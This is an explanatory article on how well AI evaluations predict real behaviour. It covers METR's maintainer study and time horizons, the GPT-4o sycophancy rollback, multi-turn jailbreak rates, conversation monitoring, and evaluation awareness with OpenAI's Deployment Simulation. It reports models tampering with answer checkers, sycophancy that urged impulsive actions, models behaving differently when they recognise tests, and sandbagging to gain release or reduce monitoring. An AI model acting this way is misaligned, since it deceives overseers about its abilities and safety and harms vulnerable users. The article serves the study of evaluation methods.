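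METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some did not fix the reported problem, as the 2024 special case would not, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers also disagree about human code. They reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate would be

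34% / 68% = 50%

After this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

Dividing by 68% has a similar purpose to converting an engine's thrust to standard conditions, but no physical law justifies it. It assumes that reviewers' disagreements affect human and AI patches in the same proportion. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of about 55 to 81%, and the corrected rate in the example could be from 42 to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. However, the gap doesn't depend on maintainers being strict about the last details, because METR found much the same result when it counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

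The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Applying the 24-point gap to newer models is also an extrapolation. Across the five models, the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that were the best of their time, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the score.

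### Tests that reject correct code

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI argued in a post that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the abilities of the best models. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises the post's two objections as contamination and faulty test design. Contamination means that a model's training data included the problems, and perhaps their solutions.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score as low as 84%. Contamination makes scores above this level hard to interpret, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce details, such as the exact wording of an error message, that nobody could infer from the bug report.

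METR's study seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the two measured different things. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected a particular patch that a maintainer would have accepted. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the tests reject, and it tested this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27. OpenAI also chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. METR's sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%.

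Tests that are too lenient raise a model's score and tests that are too strict lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on new models, now labels it "Flawed".

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 60% on another, and neither score has an obvious meaning outside its test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed expressing ability in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

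METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t. One way to write the curve is

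p / (1 − p) = (H / t)ᵇ

where H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is 1, so p is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are 4 at one hour and 0.5 at eight hours. The odds fall eightfold as the length rises eightfold, so b is 1. At one hour H/1 = 4, which makes the horizon four hours:

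| Task length for a skilled person | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The four hours describe the task's difficulty, and the model may finish in much less time. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours can also have very different success rates on different four-hour tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

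### Human time as a proxy for difficulty

METR uses the time human experts need for a task as a proxy for how difficult it is for an AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR's explanation is that longer tasks usually have more steps, and models more often fail because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step.

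How closely human completion time tracks difficulty for AI systems varies along the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise lies in the flat region, so it may have required less improvement than a tenfold rise from a longer horizon would.

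The human times are uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who were slow and gave up. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that is the same for every task shifts all the models together and doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR's stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

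### Where the tasks run out

A set of tasks can measure a model's time horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Only five tasks in the set lasted 16 hours or more.

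A calculation with the logistic curve shows why this matters. Suppose three models each complete 80% of eight-hour tasks, and METR has almost nothing longer to give them. Their horizons then depend on the slope of the curve, and the slope depends on their results on shorter tasks:

| Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | about 20 hours |
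| 97% | 80% | about 32 hours |
| 94% | 80% | about 66 hours |

The AI model that does worst on easy tasks gets the longest estimated horizon, because its success rate appears to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. A few failures on one-hour tasks, perhaps caused by a broken task, could more than triple the estimate. The logistic and single-jump models of the Challenger O-rings similarly gave different predictions outside the range of the data.

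METR's estimates for recent models have very wide margins of error. It put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, METR gave "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added this model to its chart in May, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

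Models sometimes pass a task without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. METR searches the records of each run for such cheating, and people review the suspicious ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it chose to count cheating. It considered none of these figures robust. The estimates differ so much because there are few long tasks, so changing the verdict on a handful of runs can move the curve a long way.

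In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values such as a very steep slope. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models and their answers had not changed. The change is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the published intervals did not account for the possibility of such a mistake.

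METR has since moved on to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, covers abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes additional tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some open-ended tasks. The longer tasks extend the tested range, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

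### Is the trend still informative?

People who follow METR's chart are usually more interested in the trend than in any one model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". There is good reason for this view, since the horizon has grown from seconds to hours over several years, and only a very large measurement error could hide growth on that scale. ErnestScribbler also found that errors in human task times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons.

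The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 44 hours if it doubled every 196 days, and to about 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, suggested based on the faster pace that AI might match people generally within about three years, but it also predicted that the pace would slow.

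A different objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Lee notes that goals at work change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. METR largely accepts this. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In the maintainer study, METR calculated time horizons from SWE-bench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests but only 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench covers too narrow a range of task lengths for either figure to be precise, but METR considers the large gap between them robust.

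Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with records of how AI companies use their own models. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend with a general index of AI ability gives estimates 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

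Some of this difference comes from the unit, which is the time a task takes METR's participants. They are skilled but new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A job that takes METR's participants 160 minutes could therefore take an OpenAI researcher as little as 16 minutes. Even with the full factor of ten, a considerable gap would remain, about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

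Naam also argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks in March and October. The horizons below come from fitting the logistic curve to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
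|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, calculated | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon, calculated | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks in the table, but it suggests how both sides could be right. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but by this estimate the tasks they could do reliably did not get much longer. The 50% horizon is useful for judging whether a model can do a job at all, but deciding whether to leave it unsupervised requires the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

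Averages across kinds of work also hide large differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a horizon for software tasks can't be used as the horizon for law or nursing, even if both are growing.

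In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) want to replace such inferences with large trials of people using AI systems for realistic work. They note that a correct answer can still require a good deal of checking and rework by an employee, which a benchmark doesn't record. However, their paper is a proposal, and such trials take longer than benchmarks, while new models arrive every few weeks.

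### The cost of a score that is too low

An employer who relies on an inflated score may pay for work that staff have to redo. A score that is too low can be more dangerous if a developer or regulator treats it as evidence that a model is harmless.

A score can understate a model's ability if a strict test rejects correct work or the model runs out of its allotted computation. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. When METR ran the same tasks on two systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes on the old one and 6.0 minutes on the new one, while o3 had horizons of 94 and 78 minutes. METR found statistically significant differences in both models' success rates. A determined user may spend longer than an evaluator looking for the setup that works best. Counting every dishonest pass as a failure can also understate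 a model's ability. This is reasonable when the question is whether the model did the task, but a model that gets around a checking program has demonstrated a skill that matters for security.

The maintainers' standard is also a poor guide to harm. Maintainers want readable code that follows the project's conventions and will be easy to maintain for years. Someone writing software to break into a computer needs none of this, and the program may have to work only once. Here the 50-minute estimate from the automatic tests could be more accurate than the 8-minute estimate from the maintainers.

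How often a model must succeed also depends on the use. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, there are tasks for which any success rate above zero would be transformative. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task only 10% of the time, and an attacker can try 20 times and recognise a success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

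1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Repeated attempts at a task may not be independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and retrying those tasks might not help. An average success rate of 10% could describe a model that always succeeds on one task in ten and never on the rest, or one that succeeds some of the time on every task. A safety assessor who sees only the average can't tell which kind of model is being released.

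## Chatbot safeguards: tested on short exchanges, used in long conversations

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer needs to know how it will respond when somebody asks for help with a crime or talks about suicide. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic uses these evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, so they serve as acceptance tests. Cisco, a network equipment company that also tests AI models, says the dominant safety evaluations assume that one prompt and one reply are enough to show how a model behaves under attack, but people may talk to a chatbot for hours.

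### How a fixed safety test works

Evaluators write a list of prompts and send each one to the model in a new conversation. A person or another AI model then decides whether each reply is acceptable. If the model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 98%.

A model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. Evaluators therefore add harmless requests on similar subjects and count how many the model answers. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two rates and gives more weight to refusals. Suppose the weights are two-thirds and one-third. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones then scores

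2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 80% = 90%

while a model that refuses everything scores 67%.

The grader makes mistakes too, and they matter most when bad replies are rare. Suppose 2% of replies are really unacceptable, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 3% of the good ones. The reported failure rate is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%

or more than twice the true rate. Anthropic warns that AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer replies or favour models from their own developer, as Business Standard reports. For example, a grader might pass a reply because it includes a warning, even though it also includes the harmful information.

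A simple test of this kind also fixes many conditions that vary in use:

| Condition | In a simple test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | One message | Up to hundreds of messages |
| Language | English | Any language, or a mixture |
| System instructions (text a company places before every conversation) | None, or one version | Different in each product |
| Tools | None | Web search, files, other programs |
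| Memory of earlier chats | Empty | Months of personal details |
| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks each word) | One setting, one reply per prompt | The product's settings, with many people asking similar things |

Evaluators sometimes also disable safeguards that surround the model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran its tests with some of these safeguards disabled. Such results describe the model without those safeguards, so the product that people use may be safer.

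No formula like those for engine thrust converts a refusal rate from English to Bengali, or from the first message to the two-hundredth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

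OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the update on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users took part in a trial. The evaluations generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

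OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI therefore had a requirement but no acceptance criterion for it. This differs from the Ariane 5 case, where the guidance unit's specification omitted the rocket's flight path.

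Testing under more conditions does not make up for a missing criterion. A pump that meets its limits on flow, leaks and motor current may still be putting lead into the water, and testing it at −15 °C won't reveal this unless somebody analyses the water. Likewise, more prompts in more languages would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless a grader was checking for it.

The untested conditions may also have contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

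### When users' approval is the measure

In the user trial, OpenAI judged the model partly by how often people gave its replies a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model may score higher.

The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings therefore helped both to train the model and to approve it, so their agreement across the two stages was weak evidence, like the agreement between the two thrust gauges on Air Florida Flight 90. The expert testers were a more independent check because they didn't rely on users' ratings.

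But the testers' unease was vague, and nobody had put a number on it, as with Roger Boisjoly's worry about the O-rings. A company can't hold back every update that feels slightly wrong to somebody. How much weight the testers' remarks deserved depends on how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI's account doesn't include. OpenAI nevertheless said that launching was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

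Those tests address sycophancy, the fault OpenAI already knows about. Other evaluators have been slower to include it. Artificial Analysis lists it in its risk taxonomy but leaves it for a future version of its index, which for now covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

### Less reliable in long conversations

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted him. OpenAI told Gizmodo that its safeguards, such as directing people to crisis helplines, work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it harder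 to keep safeguards consistent.

A chatbot's safeguards can "degrade" during a chat even though the model's internal parameters stay the same, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. By the two-hundredth message, that may be a very long text, written by one user and the model itself, with little resemblance to a single test question. As with the pump in the cold shed, the problem is the tested range. OpenAI already had a criterion for replies about suicide, but it was uncertain whether replies would still meet it late in a conversation.

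In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system chooses the model separately for each message and that the switch is temporary.

OpenAI released a further update on 3 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced responses falling short of OpenAI's standards by 65 to 80%. The Decoder reports that acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependency.

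OpenAI also reported that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. It matters a great deal what the 95% counts. If it counts whole conversations, one in 20 contains a failure. If it counts single replies and failures are independent, the chance that a conversation with 20 such replies contains none is only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Aigazine describes, second-hand, a chart comparing the August and October versions at different conversation lengths. The August version gave fewer safe replies as chats grew longer, while the October version stayed near 100% safe. If the description is right, this is fairly direct evidence that length itself had been a problem and that the update largely corrected it, at least on the developer's own test.

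In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

### Monitoring conversations in use

Anthropic now also checks conversations as they happen. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model, Claude, assesses the safety of the conversation after each of its replies, names any harm involved, and gives a priority score for human reviewers. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

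Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones. Only 7% of its flags would be correct, so reviewers need the priority scores.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both systems missed. A conversation that has led the model to give a bad answer might also lead it to judge that answer leniently. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

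### Do more turns weaken a safeguard or give it more chances to fail?

Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The share of attempts that got past a model's safeguards ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. In November 2025, the same researchers had reported that models with downloadable weights were two to ten times as vulnerable to attacks over several turns as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

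Part of such an increase is simple arithmetic, as with an attacker's repeated attempts at a task. If 2% of replies are unacceptable and failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply rises with the number of turns:

| Turns | Chance of at least one bad reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |

A model can therefore fail far more often in long conversations even if its hundredth reply is as reliable as its first. A third difference between the two kinds of test is that the attackers in Cisco's tests could adapt to the model's answers.

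An article reposted on longform.social reports that single-prompt attacks on each of three Amazon models succeeded more than three times as often as multi-turn attacks. Extra attempts at the same request can't lower the chance that at least one succeeds, so the two tests probably differed in their requests or methods as well as in the number of turns.

Evaluators could isolate the effect of conversation length by asking the same test question at the start of a conversation and after 20 or 200 ordinary messages, keeping the language, settings and grader the same. The comparison in OpenAI's chart seems closer to this design than Cisco's study. Cisco's results are still relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the total risk over a conversation matters whatever causes it. They also show that a low single-prompt rate can't substitute for the rate over a whole conversation.

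### Anthropic's criticism of refusal rates

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations, based on its experience running them. One concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals, but a person in distress may need sympathy and help reaching someone. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

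A high refusal rate on suicide questions could therefore be evidence of danger. Adding harmless requests to the test would not fully correct this, because a message from somebody in crisis is neither a harmful request nor a harmless one. The evaluator has to define a good reply, and Anthropic recommends involving psychologists or other specialists in this.

The company also warns that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. It recommends testing the model in conversations where a second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer. In one example, a user's questions look harmless individually, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam against vulnerable people. The model fails the test if any of its replies is inappropriate.

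Testing whole conversations with a simulated user matches real use better, but it makes scores harder to compare. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, a model passes about 95% of five-turn conversations and 82% of twenty-turn ones, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of turns. Conversations also differ from run to run, and the simulated user may not write like a real teenager or fraudster.

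### Why developers keep fixed tests

Because a fixed test repeats the same prompts, it can detect small changes. Suppose a model's old version fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and its new version fails 30. If each version had received its own random set of prompts, chance could easily explain the difference. With the same prompts, evaluators can compare the versions prompt by prompt. They might find that both versions fail 16 of the prompts, the old one alone fails 4 and the new one alone fails 14. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. Evaluators can also read those 14 replies to find out what went wrong.

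Such a drop between versions is called a regression. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, explains that the company often turns a known failure into a fixed evaluation and tracks it across generations of models. If OpenAI had done this for sycophancy before April 2025, it might have caught the GPT-4o problem before launch.

Fixed tests also give outsiders a common basis for comparing models. OpenAI found in one study that models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to behave better in production, although the rates of good behaviour differed between the two settings. A test can therefore rank models usefully even if it doesn't accurately predict how often they will behave well in production.

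Cisco's study limits this defence. It used the same prompts and test software for every model, but DIGIT reports that the single-prompt and multi-turn tests ranked the models differently. OpenAI's and Cisco's findings are compatible, since OpenAI examined its own models in production and Cisco examined deliberate attacks. A buyer can reasonably use a single-prompt ranking to choose a model for short exchanges, but should ask for other evidence when choosing one for long conversations.

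### What a good score supports

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety evaluation like a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable replies to all 1,000 prompts in a fixed test. If the prompts are a random sample of similar requests and the grader is accurate, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the chatbot fails on no more than 0.3% of such requests.

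That claim applies only to the model version and settings tested, and only to the faults the grader looked for. It can also be true of a widely used product that fails many times. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If one in 1,000 of them sent one such request a week, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 1,500 bad replies every week.

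Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such results. A developer can reduce the problem by limiting use to conditions similar to those in the test. For example, a shop could limit its assistant to English, keep no memory of customers, start a new conversation after five messages, and test conversations up to that length. The developer of a companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation can't limit use this way without removing the feature people want.

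## Predicting a model's behaviour in use when it may recognise the test

A shop can limit its assistant to conditions like those in its tests, but this helps only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Engineers can assume this of most hardware. An O-ring responds to temperature, pressure and the width of the gap it seals, so it acts the same in a laboratory rig as in a rocket if those match. A language model responds to text, and test text often looks unlike anything a real user would write. A model could therefore behave well in tests and badly in use, even if evaluators had matched every other condition they could think of.

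Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. People wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anybody intending it.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply consciousness, since a model only has to pick up cues that indicate a test. The ability matters for safety if the model's answers then depend on those cues.

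Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured test recognition in three ways on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model. They gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They used another monitor to look for "metagaming", reasoning about who or what is checking the work.

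| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and tasks that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. The separate copy relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

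None of these measures shows directly how often a model notices a test while working on it. The separate copy was asked whether it was seeing a test, so its answers show only that the cues were there to find. The monitors could count only what GPT-5.2 wrote down. In the alignment tests, the separate copy recognised nearly every conversation as a test, but GPT-5.2 mentioned an evaluation in at most about a quarter of them. In the others, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and not mentioned it in its chain of thought. The written mentions therefore give a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher.

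### Errors in both directions

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the same concern about the company's own models. According to Business Standard, Anthropic found that the models recognised an evaluation in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, because methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect.

The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A person might instruct a model to do this on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the model might do it to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Its capability score would then be too low, and a dangerous model might look harmless.

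Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from records of real work inside the company. It also wants safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, and gives monitoring during use as an example. Monitoring may have a related weakness, because a model that knew its gaps could exploit them. According to the report, models may know more about how people oversee them than researchers think.

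Evaluation awareness may make a model look less safe than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes an OpenAI study in which models with high rates of metagaming followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. This may be because a model treats an artificial task as a puzzle and a warning in it as part of the puzzle.

Evaluators therefore often don't know whether evaluation awareness has made a particular score too high or too low, and can't correct for it.

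### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to reduce the problem is to stop writing test prompts and use real ones. OpenAI published a method for this in June 2026, called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in their paper. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, after software has removed identifying details.
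2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model, following fixed instructions, decides whether the reply contains any of the kinds of misbehaviour on a list. The share of replies that do is the forecast for each kind.
5. After release, evaluators apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

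If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Few safety tests produce a prediction that anyone can check this way. The 11 °C allowance for spacecraft comes from the same kind of check.

The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. On the other two measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

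In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference in style. Some evidence on this comes from GPT-5.4, which continued conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2. It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones. This is reassuring, but only about awareness that the model puts into words.

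### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

Williams and colleagues studied four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. They listed 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team analysed the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts, even though these were made after the release.

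The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

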